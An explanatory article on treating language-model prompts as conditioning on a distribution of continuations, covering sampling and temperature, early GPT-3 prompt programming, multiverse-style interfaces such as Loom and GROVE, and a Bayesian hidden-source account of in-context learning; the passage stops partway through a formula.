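# Prompts as Conditioning: Language Model Output as a Distribution over Possible Continuations

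## How a language model turns a prompt into text

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. The text a person supplies is the *prompt*, and any text the model could produce after it is a *continuation*. People usually talk about prompts as instructions that the system either follows or fails to follow, but a prompt can also be viewed as evidence that makes some continuations likely and others unlikely. This view goes back to the first users of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. On this view, the text on the screen is one draw from a very large set of possible continuations. In statistics, narrowing a set of possibilities in this way is called *conditioning*.

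### Tokens and the sampling loop

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words, but text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model computes a score (a *logit*) for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the textbook's example, simplified to a four-word vocabulary, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

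To generate text, a program runs a loop. It computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token at random in proportion to them, appends that token to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model. The loop stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. Each appended token affects later probabilities just as the prompt does, so one chance draw early on can change everything after it.

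The probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to reduce the average penalty. Truth, politeness and usefulness affect the penalty only to the extent that they help predict the text.

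### The tree of continuations

Given the prompt "The door opened and", a language model might assign the next token a probability of 0.5 for "a", 0.3 for "the" and 0.2 for "she" (all numbers here are invented). Each of these tokens has its own set of possible continuations. After "a", the token "man" might have probability 0.2, and after "a man", "entered" might have 0.3. After "she", "stepped" might have 0.5, and after "she stepped", "inside" might have 0.6.

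The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities along its path. For a prompt x and a continuation of N tokens, y₁ to y_N:

P(y₁ … y_N | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁ … y_N₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". "A man entered" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, while "she stepped inside" has 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06. The second is twice as likely, although it starts with the least likely token.

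The product of token probabilities shrinks fast as a passage gets longer. If every token in a 100-token passage had a probability of one half, that exact passage would turn up about once in 10³⁰ runs. A single output is therefore weak evidence of how a model responds to a prompt, and estimating the distribution takes many samples. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, kept the alternative continuations, extended each in turn, and called the resulting tree a multiverse. They observed that GPT-3 branches unevenly, with more than 99% of the probability on one token at some points and the probability spread over many tokens at others.

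### Temperature and the number of branches

A program can always take the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive. Plain random sampling instead draws each token according to the model's probabilities. Each odd token is rare, but there are so many of them that together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences.

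The usual compromise is a setting called *temperature*, written T. The program divides every logit by T before applying softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal instead.

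| After "The door opened and" (invented numbers) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "the" | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| "she" | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Equivalent number of equally likely branches | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, and it can do little to even out a very lopsided distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, describe a case where the top two logits are 14 units apart. A 70/30 split between those two options would require a temperature near 17, but the service they used allows at most 2.

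The last row of the table comes from *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a draw is. Entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each option and ln is the natural logarithm. When k options are equally likely, e^H equals k, so e^H can also serve as a count of branches when the probabilities are unequal. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of about 1.03, which corresponds to about 2.8 branches. The count is below three because the draw is slightly more predictable than a draw from three equally likely tokens.

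Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, extend the count to whole texts. They divide the entropy of the full continuation by its length N and define the *branching factor* as B = exp(H/N). A tree with B branches at each of N steps would have as many endings as the model effectively has continuations. In the Llama models they measured, B usually fell as the text grew longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the text generated so far with random tokens, B jumped, then fell again as the model continued. This suggests that text the model has already produced narrows what comes next, much as a prompt does. Adding detail to the prompt did not always lower B. In a task with lists of forbidden words, longer lists could raise it, perhaps because negative conditions are hard to process.

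Counting the branches in a model's tree does not show whether they match what people would write. Most longer passages occur only once in the training text, so that text rarely shows the range of ways people might have continued them. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) compared models' predictions with human answers, using 55 English passages in which about 40 people had supplied the next word at each of 2,687 points. Their measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Two halves of the human answers differed by 0.42 on average, because the groups were small. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, differed from the human answers by 0.64, the much larger BLOOM by 0.61 and ChatGPT by 0.76. GPT-2 did worst where many next words were plausible. All three models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's tree accurately represents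 what people would write.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The *conditional probability* of A given B is the share of the B cases in which A also holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose that of every 100 letters arriving at a house, 20 are personal and 80 are advertisements (these numbers are also invented). Sixteen of the personal letters and four of the advertisements have handwritten addresses. Conditioning on a handwritten address means ignoring the 80 letters without one and calculating the probability among the 20 that remain. Sixteen of those 20 are personal, so the probability that a letter with a handwritten address is personal is 16/20, or 0.8.

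*Bayes' rule* gets the same answer from different ingredients. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* odds, before anyone looks at the envelope, are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* compares the probability of the evidence under the two hypotheses. Handwriting appears on 80% of personal letters and 5% of advertisements, a ratio of 16. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives *posterior* odds of 16 to 4, or 4 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.8. Further clues multiply the odds in the same way. If 90% of personal letters and 30% of advertisements bear a real stamp, a stamp triples the odds to 12 to 1, provided that stamps and handwriting occur independently within each kind of letter.

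A language model's sampling loop, started from a blank, could produce many texts, each with some probability. If we keep only the texts that begin with the prompt and scale up their probabilities until they add up to 1, we get the distribution over continuations given by the product formula for next-token probabilities. In this sense, every model that runs the loop conditions on its prompt, as a matter of arithmetic. A stronger claim, based on Bayes' rule, is that a model's probabilities shift as they would if it were weighing hypotheses about a hidden source of the prompt, such as its author or genre. That claim doesn't follow from the arithmetic and has to be tested by experiment.

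### Base models and post-trained models

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) defines a *base model* as one that has had only this training. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses. Special markers separate the request from the response, and only errors in predicting the response affect the training. In preference alignment, the model trains on pairs of responses to the same request, which makes the response that raters chose more likely relative to the one they rejected. The last stage rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as math problems.

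InstructGPT was an early product of this approach. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on responses that people had written to customers' prompts, then trained it further using people's rankings of its outputs as a reward. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

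A post-trained model generates text through the same loop. A chat service puts the user's message between markers and places a *system prompt* before it, a standing text that sets the model's role and tone. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long. The model conditions on all of this text, so the user's message may be a small part of the prompt. Post-training also changes the distribution itself, often making it much narrower.

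The two kinds of model are now less distinct. Many developers add a stage called mid-training, between pre-training and post-training, that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models are trained on instruction data at this stage. A model released as "base" may therefore have been trained on many requests followed by compliant answers.

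### Two readings of "Write a poem about trees"

When a model is given only the prompt "Write a poem about trees", the *command reading* treats the prompt as an order that the model obeys well or badly. The *conditioning reading* treats it as the first line of a document, and the model's probabilities as a guess at the next line.

The command and conditioning readings both predict that a post-trained model will write a poem, since its later training consisted largely of requests followed by their fulfilment. They differ about a base model. The command reading still predicts a poem, though perhaps a clumsy one, and any failures should look like failed attempts at verse. The conditioning reading predicts the mixture of things that follow such a line in existing text. If the line came from a school worksheet, for example, the next one might be "Write a poem about the sea", a minimum length, or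 the homework's due date. A poem could also follow, because some pages print an exercise together with a pupil's answer.

Early reports on GPT-3 support the view of prompts as conditioning. *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well write more requests of the same form, for explanations of climate change or the big bang. Leike said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model treated the prompt like text on a random webpage. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. The blog Astral Codex Ten asked GPT-3 to write a poem about trees and reported that the model bungled it. This evidence is anecdotal, and Leike's comments date from the day OpenAI announced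 InstructGPT as GPT-3's replacement.

Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to correct it. Chan and colleagues point out that a base model given a multiple-choice question followed by "Answer:" might therefore produce a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. This output is a good continuation of a textbook page, even though it would be a reasoning mistake if the prompt were read as a command.

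In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics problems with no surrounding text, and had another model judge whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. It and the Llama model answered more often when the question was placed inside a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant, as one would expect if the prompt determines what kind of document the model continues. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without this description. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had pre-trained the models on questions joined directly to answers. If so, the Qwen results also fit the conditioning account, because answers usually followed questions in the training text. A base model that answers a question could therefore be either obeying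 a request or continuing a familiar pattern, and only someone who knows what was in the training text can tell which.

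## 2020–2021: prompts as document openings, outputs as branching stories

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside testers in mid-2020. It was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so users worked out by trial and error how to get the text they wanted and shared what they learned on blogs and social media. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gathered these methods and tried to explain why they worked. They credited Gwern Branwen, a writer who had prompted GPT-3 for poems, parodies and stories, with the most comprehensive survey of the model's abilities.

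### Orders that failed and openings that worked

GPT-3 often failed to follow direct instructions. A request to summarize the plot of Harry Potter in the style of Ernest Hemingway could produce a dozen profane reviews of twentieth-century literature. When Branwen asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 would begin one and then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. Writing the first two or three sentences of a parody into the prompt fixed this. Branwen's general advice was to imagine that somebody had already written the desired text, and to ask how its first few sentences would read. Instead of requesting a simple summary, for example, a prompt could open with a parent reporting that a second grader had asked what a passage meant. In existing text, a plain explanation tends to follow such an opening.

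Many people first used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on it. One player, who posted as KaryoKleptid, wrote dialogues in which the model worked through math problems step by step, with results that Reynolds and McDonell called impressive. Evidence from the game is hard to interpret because its makers had trained their version further on adventure stories and used the older GPT-2 for the first reply to a player's own prompt. A failure in AI Dungeon could therefore have come from the game's setup rather than from GPT-3.

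In one anecdote from these years, a user asked GPT-3 a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a correct one. The new prompt added no facts about the subject, but it suggested a different kind of text. A bare question might come from a forum where people guess, while a question put to a super-smart AI belongs in a story where the AI answers correctly. Controlled tests of expert prompts came later, and this anecdote is weak evidence because sampling is random and the original prompt might also have succeeded on a second try.

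In the blog post *GPT-3*, Arram Sabeti (2020) made a more careful comparison. Sabeti gave the model an invented title and author, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik, and changed only the line above them. The four versions of that line were, in order: a description of the text as "an award winning short story", a description of it as just "a short story", a note from the supposed author reading "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and a credit to a named source. Sabeti expected the quality to fall in that order and, after reading five stories for each opening, judged that it had. One of the "award winning" stories compared a crowd around a ship to "pilgrims at an altar". The stories under the last opening had more spelling and grammar mistakes.

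None of these openings asks for good writing, but a prize and the word "plz" are both evidence about the author's skill. However, Sabeti knew which opening had produced each story, and five stories per opening is a small sample. Sabeti also mentions that in 4 of 24 tries GPT-3 wrote something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. This may be more telling, because a copyright notice is hard to explain as a failed attempt to obey a request for fiction, but it is a plausible next line on a printed page that has just given a title and an author.

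The same approach worked on tasks with a single right answer. The pseudonymous researcher Janus, who started with AI Dungeon and later got direct access to GPT-3, found that the model sorted numbers better when the prompt resembled the output of a Python program running `list.sort()` than when it used the instruction "sort the following list". According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to Janus's collected writings, the plain request may lead the model to imitate a person who sorts the list incorrectly.

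Document openings had limits too. To get a program without bugs, a user had to write an opening that made flawless code the likely continuation, and few real documents have such an opening. The preface, written by someone who once lived in a group house with Janus, reports that everyone there tried and failed to get accurate stock prices from the base version of GPT-4. Stock prices are hard for anyone to predict, so even a page that opens like an excellent forecast usually goes on to give the wrong prices.

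### A distribution over anyone who might be writing

Reynolds and McDonell explained these results by arguing that GPT-3's output is a distribution over the ways *any* person could continue the prompt, in any context that might plausibly have produced it. They argued this because GPT-3 learned from books, articles, blogs and comments by a great many people. A single person who reads a prompt usually settles on one context and continues the text to fit it. If the prompt is ambiguous, two of GPT-3's outputs can contradict each other as if different people had written them, and each can still be a reasonable continuation.

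People who write instructions normally check that the words describe what they want. Reynolds and McDonell add a second condition for a good prompt: it should be *inconsistent* with everything the user does not want. In their method, the user finds a plausible but unwanted continuation, then adds a cue that makes it implausible.

Their main example starts with "Translate French to English:", followed on the same line by an odd French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi" (my body is a transformer of the self). GPT-3's most common failure is to write another French sentence. This fits a document in which the French passage is several sentences long and has only just started, though it is a strange mistake if the prompt is read as a clear command.

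A line break after the French sentence makes it more likely that the passage has ended and that English comes next, but the French could still continue, because a passage to be translated can run over several lines. Changing the first line to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps further, since it implies that there is only one sentence. Quotation marks around the French mark where it begins and ends, but a longer French passage could itself contain quoted dialogue. The most reliable prompt puts "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on a new line after it, so that almost any reasonable continuation is a translation.

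In terms of Bayes' rule, each of these cues multiplies the odds that an English translation comes next. The cues don't teach the model any French or make the command more forceful. Reynolds and McDonell gave no success rates for the separate steps, so the ranking of the cues rests on their experience with the model.

### The translation experiment

Reynolds and McDonell did test the labelled format on a larger scale, using WMT'14, a standard collection of French sentences with English translations, and two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold as Babbage and Curie. They inferred that these models had 6.7 billion and 13 billion weights, since OpenAI had not published the sizes. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

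They compared three kinds of prompt for translating French into English. One copied the format from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The "simple colon" prompt used only the labels "French:" and "English:". The "master translator" prompt introduced the answer with the words "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". Some versions also included example translations before the sentence to translate.

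| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while OpenAI's format scored 27.9 with ten. Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered its score to 27.6, and ten examples only brought it back to its starting level. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model had treated the single example as an earlier part of the same narrative, so its content leaked into the translation. The prompt was ambiguous, because a pair of French and English sentences followed by another French sentence could also be a bilingual story.

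The results on Babbage were less clear. With no examples, the colon prompt scored 23.5, below the 25.1 for OpenAI's format with ten examples. The master translator prompt scored slightly higher than both, at 26.5.

Reynolds and McDonell tested only one task, which they attributed to limited money and time. Their comparison may also have favored the new prompts. OpenAI had reported a score of 31.4 for the 13-billion-weight model with one example, but its format reached only 24.1 when Reynolds and McDonell tried to reproduce the result on Curie. They suggest that OpenAI's service had changed or that some settings differed. OpenAI's published score with 64 examples, 38.3, was also higher than any they obtained. The experiment does show that a small change in format, with no examples, can raise the score more than adding ten examples. With no examples, the new format scored 14.6 points higher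 than OpenAI's on Curie.

An average BLEU score also doesn't distinguish a bad translation from a failure to attempt one. With OpenAI's format and no examples, GPT-3 often wrote another sentence in French, or left blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell recommended that researchers report scores both with and without such cases. Unlike a bad translation, which shows a lack of skill, a row of underscores may mean that the model treated the prompt as a worksheet.

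### Finding a task or learning it

Reynolds and McDonell proposed that the solved examples in a *few-shot* prompt mostly indicate which of the model's existing skills the text requires, which they called *task location*. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had reported that scores rose with the number of examples, so it was natural to conclude that the model learned the task from them.

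Their argument is easiest to follow for translation. Ten sentence pairs contain only a tiny part of French vocabulary and grammar, so a model that translates well after reading them must have known French already. If the examples only identify the task, a clear label should be able to replace them. Curie scored nearly the same with no examples as with ten, which fits this prediction. The harm done by a single example also fits, because one example can suggest the wrong kind of document, while a long list of similar pairs makes it likely that the next item will be another pair.

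Reynolds and McDonell also proposed a sharper test that they did not run. If they are right, removing the outputs that never attempted a translation should bring the scores with 0 and 64 examples close together. If examples instead teach the model to translate better, a gap should remain.

Examples can do more than task location explains. Suppose someone invents a language that adds "ro" to the end of every English word. The training text has no label for this language, so an example has to supply the rule. Reynolds and McDonell themselves recommend examples for tasks with an unusual format. *In-context learning* refers to any change in a model's predictions that comes from examples in the prompt, without a change to its weights. The term covers both the French case and the invented language, although only the second requires the model to learn something new.

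### Characters and situations as shorthand

For tasks that are hard to describe and tedious to demonstrate, Reynolds and McDonell suggested naming what they called a *memetic proxy*, a character or situation that already implies the desired behaviour. A user who wants a moral question answered from a particular outlook could write a prompt that puts it to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand. Each name implies opinions, and assumptions about what the question means, that would take paragraphs to spell out.

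They give another example of how instructions can backfire. A user wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out the user's mistakes. A prompt that lists these wishes might lead to a comic dialogue in which the other speaker always says the user is wrong and grows more and more exasperated, because someone who has to ask for correction in such terms could well be a character in a comedy. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same wishes without stating them, and each exchange in that style makes the next more likely to follow it.

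The choice of character can also be left to the model. One of their prompts is a short story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. For a question about how to align artificial general intelligence with human interests, the model produced the name Elon Musk. The story's narrator was surprised, having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. A model that continues documents may produce a name because it often appears near the topic, even if that person is not the best qualified.

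Reynolds and McDonell treated multi-step problems the same way. If a model has to give its answer in the first token, it must compute that answer in one pass, and anything it writes afterwards can only justify that answer. So they wrote the opening of a worked solution, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." In one of their examples, f(x) is x times x and the task is to find f(f(3)). GPT-3 correctly wrote that f(3) is 9, but then gave the final answer as 27 instead of 81. The opening led GPT-3 to write out steps but did not ensure that they were correct.

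### Many worlds

In *Multiversal views on language models*, also from February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell turned from getting one good output to exploring the whole tree of continuations. They compared this tree to the branching reality described by the *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum mechanics. Quantum theory gives probabilities for the possible results of a measurement, but an observer sees only one. On the many-worlds interpretation, all the results happen, each in its own branch, and the branches then develop separately. The prompt corresponds to the present state of the world, the model to the physical law that governs how that state changes, and each continuation to a branch with a share of the total probability.

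The many-worlds analogy is a good reminder that the output on the screen has no special status among the possible outputs, but many-worlds physics differs from text generation in two ways. In the physics, every branch exists whether or not anyone observes it. A computer could calculate the probabilities of a prompt's unsampled continuations, but the model hasn't generated them. A writer can also compare two continuations, go back to the point where they split and change the text before it, while an observer in one physical branch can't visit another.

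Another difference is that a text never fully specifies the scene its continuations start from, whereas in quantum theory the state of the world at a given moment is completely specified, even if nobody knows it. The text may leave out what is in a character's pocket, whether the narrator is honest or what year it is, and continuations can fill these gaps in different ways.

### Uncertainty about the present and about the future

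Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two reasons why continuations diverge. One is *interpretational multiplicity*, which is uncertainty about present facts that the text leaves open. The other is *dynamic multiplicity*, which is uncertainty about what happens next and would remain even if the text settled every present fact.

A story's future can be uncertain even when no fact about the scene is missing. For example, a hero and a mentor might reach a frozen river after the text has established that the ice will hold, that their pursuers are an hour behind and that the mentor is loyal. The hero could still either cross or turn around and fight.

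The Astral Codex Ten post *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes a good example of uncertainty about the present that Janus came across. GPT-3 is writing a story set in the Victorian era and mistakenly has a character take out her cell phone. The phone is now part of the text that the model conditions on, so a continuation has to fit a story in which Victorians carry phones. Dream sequences, odd science fiction and stories about simulated worlds fit better than most ordinary historical novels, so the characters start to remark on the inconsistencies and wonder whether their world is real. They seem to become self-aware because the text now most resembles a different kind of story.

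In nonfiction too, the model's own mistakes can be evidence of what kind of document it is continuing. Astral Codex Ten reports, without giving a rate, that GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence, then wrote that this was an example of text produced by a transformer language model. GPT-3's training text included discussions of GPT-2, and many of them quoted GPT-2 getting stuck this way. A page that repeats the same sentence over and over is therefore quite likely to be about language models.

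Next-token probabilities alone don't show whether the uncertainty is about a story's present or its future. Suppose a story stops just before a character reads a medical result, and the model gives "positive" and "negative" half the probability each. This uncertainty is about the present, because the result is already in the envelope. If the story stops while a coin is in the air, the model may give "heads" and "tails" the same probabilities, but the uncertainty is about the future. A writer can shift the odds of the medical result by adding an earlier sentence about the patient's symptoms, but no ordinary description of the coin will shift the odds of the toss.

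### Fiction and the Loom interface

Fiction was a natural model for this way of thinking because a story can continue in many acceptable ways, while a factual question usually has one right answer. Reynolds and McDonell argue that human imagination also works as a multiverse generator, and that this is central to how people read and write fiction. A reader halfway through a detective novel has several suspects in mind and several endings for each, and the next chapter rules out some of them. The writer knows of more branches than appear in the book.

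Ordinary writing software shows only one version of a text. According to the *Preface*, AI Dungeon and OpenAI's website at the time also produced only one continuation per request. Reynolds and McDonell developed and tested an interface that, according to the web article *Multiverse Writing*, uses GPT-3 to help writers create "multiverse stories". Janus developed Loom, a tool that Astral Codex Ten describes as turning stories into branching trees. A user enters the start of a text, asks for several continuations, picks one to extend, and can return to any earlier branching point to try another.

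A program that grows such a tree automatically has to decide where to branch. Splitting after a fixed number of tokens works badly because GPT-3's uncertainty varies widely from one token to the next. If the story mentions "the United States of", forcing several different next words would mostly produce nonsense. A few words later, at the start of a new sentence, dozens of words might be plausible, and a single branch would miss most of the possible continuations. Reynolds and McDonell proposed *adaptive branching*, which creates new branches where the model spreads its probability over many tokens and otherwise continues in a single line.

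Loom makes it easy to misjudge a model. Astral Codex Ten quotes a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, generated with Loom, in which a professor describes magical books that contain many possible narratives at once. The blog calls the example a rigged demo, because Janus spent a long time choosing among completions and kept a favourite, and the blog then quoted the best parts. A user who chooses the best of five continuations at each of ten points reads only 50 short passages, but the finished story is one of 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible paths. It shows that a remarkable path exists in the tree, but is little evidence of what GPT-3 would write on a typical run. Even without Loom, early users chose what to publish. Branwen estimated that with a well-tuned prompt about one GPT-3 poem in five was worth showing to others, compared with one in 50 to 100 for GPT-2.

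### The chess engine objection

One objection to calling a language model a multiverse generator is that the label also fits a chess engine, or any program that chooses among options in several steps. A chess engine generates a branching tree and scores the legal moves at each position, and a softmax function could turn those scores into probabilities, as it does with a language model's logits. On this view, the label seems insightful only because a language model's branches are stories, and people enjoy reading meaning into stories.

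The objection is right about the tree. Outputs branch, with some branches likelier than others, because of the sampling loop, and this would be equally true of a model that had learned nothing about language. Uncertainty about both the present and the future is more distinctive, since a text always leaves part of its scene open while a chess position hides nothing, but poker involves both kinds too. A poker program has to consider what its opponent might hold as well as which cards will come next.

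A language model differs from the poker program in the range of things that could be hidden and in where their probabilities come from. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands, and the rules of the game fix how likely each is at the deal. Nobody can list the situations that might lie behind a line of text, and their probabilities depend on what people have written. The claims about GPT-3 that experiments could refute were about probabilities of this second kind: that a line break after a French sentence makes English more likely, or that "plz" leads to worse prose. Those claims come from the conditioning view, and someone could accept all of them without the idea of a multiverse, which has mainly been useful for designing interfaces.

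### Showing users many outputs in 2026

Most chat products still show one answer at a time. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. These researchers distrusted single outputs but had few tools for examining many. Most sampled five to ten and read through them. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times. Another pointed out that when you compare two models, a single output from one could just as well have come from the other.

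Reif and colleagues then built GROVE, which draws many outputs as one graph. It merges words with similar meanings and contexts, so outputs can separate and rejoin, whereas a tree repeats a phrase in every branch where it occurs. Thicker parts of the graph mark what the outputs have in common. When the researchers asked a model for short biographies of made-up historical figures, most of the characters were named Elara, which a reader could not have noticed from a single biography. Merging could let a reader follow the start of one output into the end of another and read a text the model never produced, so GROVE draws each real output as a continuous line.

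Three online studies, with 47, 44 and 40 participants, compared the graph with a plain list of the same outputs. In one study, people saw two sets of outputs generated at slightly different temperatures and had to say which set was more diverse. They were right 12 percentage points more often with the graph. In the other two studies, people were right more often with the list, by about 6 points on questions about the outputs of a single prompt, such as which name appeared most often, and by 10 points on questions about how the outputs of two prompts differed. Many participants ran out of time on one of the two interfaces, so the diversity result rests on 36 people and the single-prompt result on 26. Eighty percent of participants responded positively when asked about having both views together.

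Another tool, presented in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), branches over ideas instead of words. Ordinary samples can differ in wording but rest on the same assumptions. Here, a model identifies the decisions behind an answer and the user can change them. For the question "Should we fear death?", one decision is what death means. If it means nothing for the person who dies, there may be nothing to fear, but if it takes away a future they would have had, fear looks more reasonable. This comes close to Reynolds and McDonell's uncertainty about the present, since the branches come from different readings of the same question.

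Ye, Huang and colleagues tried the tool with 15 people, five each in philosophy, AI alignment and poetry. All five philosophy students revised their essays after using it, and many traced the disagreement to how the question was interpreted. In the alignment group, all five computer science students changed either their ideal response to a contested prompt or the factors they cared about. Four of the five poets learned something new about poetry. The philosophy students and the poets had first used an ordinary chat system for up to 20 minutes, so some of them might have changed their minds just because they had spent longer on the question.

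## 2021–2022: the prompt as evidence about a hidden source

Reynolds and McDonell had described GPT-3's output as a distribution over everyone who might be writing. Later in 2021, Xie, Liang and colleagues gave a similar idea a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assumed that every training document has a *hidden source*, which they called a concept. Nobody observes the source directly, but it shapes the whole text. In their example, the source is the pattern of a short Wikipedia biography, which usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation.

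### The mixture formula

Let z stand for a hidden source. If the training text is a mixture of sources, a model that has learned it perfectly makes predictions as follows:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ_z P(continuation | prompt, z) × P(z | prompt)

Each source has its own way of continuing the prompt. The formula averages these predictions and gives each source a weight, which is its probability given the prompt. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

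P(z | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | z) × P(z)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula only requires the model's probabilities to come out as if the model stored a list of sources, whether or not it does.

Suppose the French prompt from Reynolds and McDonell could appear in only three kinds of document: a translation exercise with answers, a passage of French prose, and a blank worksheet. After the French sentence, their probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 (all numbers here are invented). The next line reads "English:", which has a likelihood of 0.8 in the exercise, 0.02 in the prose and 0.3 on the worksheet. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.24, 0.01 and 0.06, which add up to 0.31. Dividing each product by 0.31 gives updated probabilities of about 0.77, 0.03 and 0.19.

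If the prompt also includes a phrase about a masterful French translator, and that phrase has likelihoods of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01, the products become 0.12, 0.0005 and 0.0006. The exercise then has a probability of about 0.99.

| Hidden source (invented numbers) | French sentence only | With "English:" | With the translator phrase too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation exercise | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
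| French prose | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Blank worksheet | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Equivalent number of equally likely sources | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

If the next line is an English translation with probability 0.9 in the exercise, 0.5 in the prose and 0.05 on the worksheet, the mixture formula gives a translation a probability of about 0.72 after "English:" and 0.89 after both cues. More evidence for the exercise can't raise this above 0.9, because even the exercise continues differently 10% of the time.

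Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the cues occur independently within each kind of document. That is doubtful here, since the phrase Reynolds and McDonell used itself ends in "English:". Treating overlapping cues as independent counts the same evidence twice and makes the result too confident. The exact calculation uses the probability of the second cue given the kind of document and the first cue.

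### What Xie and colleagues proved

For their proof, Xie and colleagues used a simple kind of text generator, the *hidden Markov model*. It is in one of several states that a reader can't see. At each step it picks its next state using probabilities from a fixed table, then writes a token that depends on that state. Each hidden source has its own table. To produce a document, the process picks a source at random and uses that source's table for every token.

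A prompt with solved examples doesn't look like any of these documents. One of the paper's prompts has three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. A biography would rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each transition between examples adds noise to the inference. Standard theorems about Bayesian learning don't cover this case because they usually assume that the evidence comes from the process the learner is modeling.

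The proof compares the right source, z*, with each rival z. After n examples, the likelihood of the rival relative to the right source is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks toward zero. At r = −0.5, for instance, ten examples multiply the rival's odds by about 0.007 and twenty by about 0.00005. Xie and colleagues show that r does settle at a negative value if the following holds for every rival:

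KL₁(z* ‖ z) + … + KL_k(z* ‖ z) > ε_start + ε_delim

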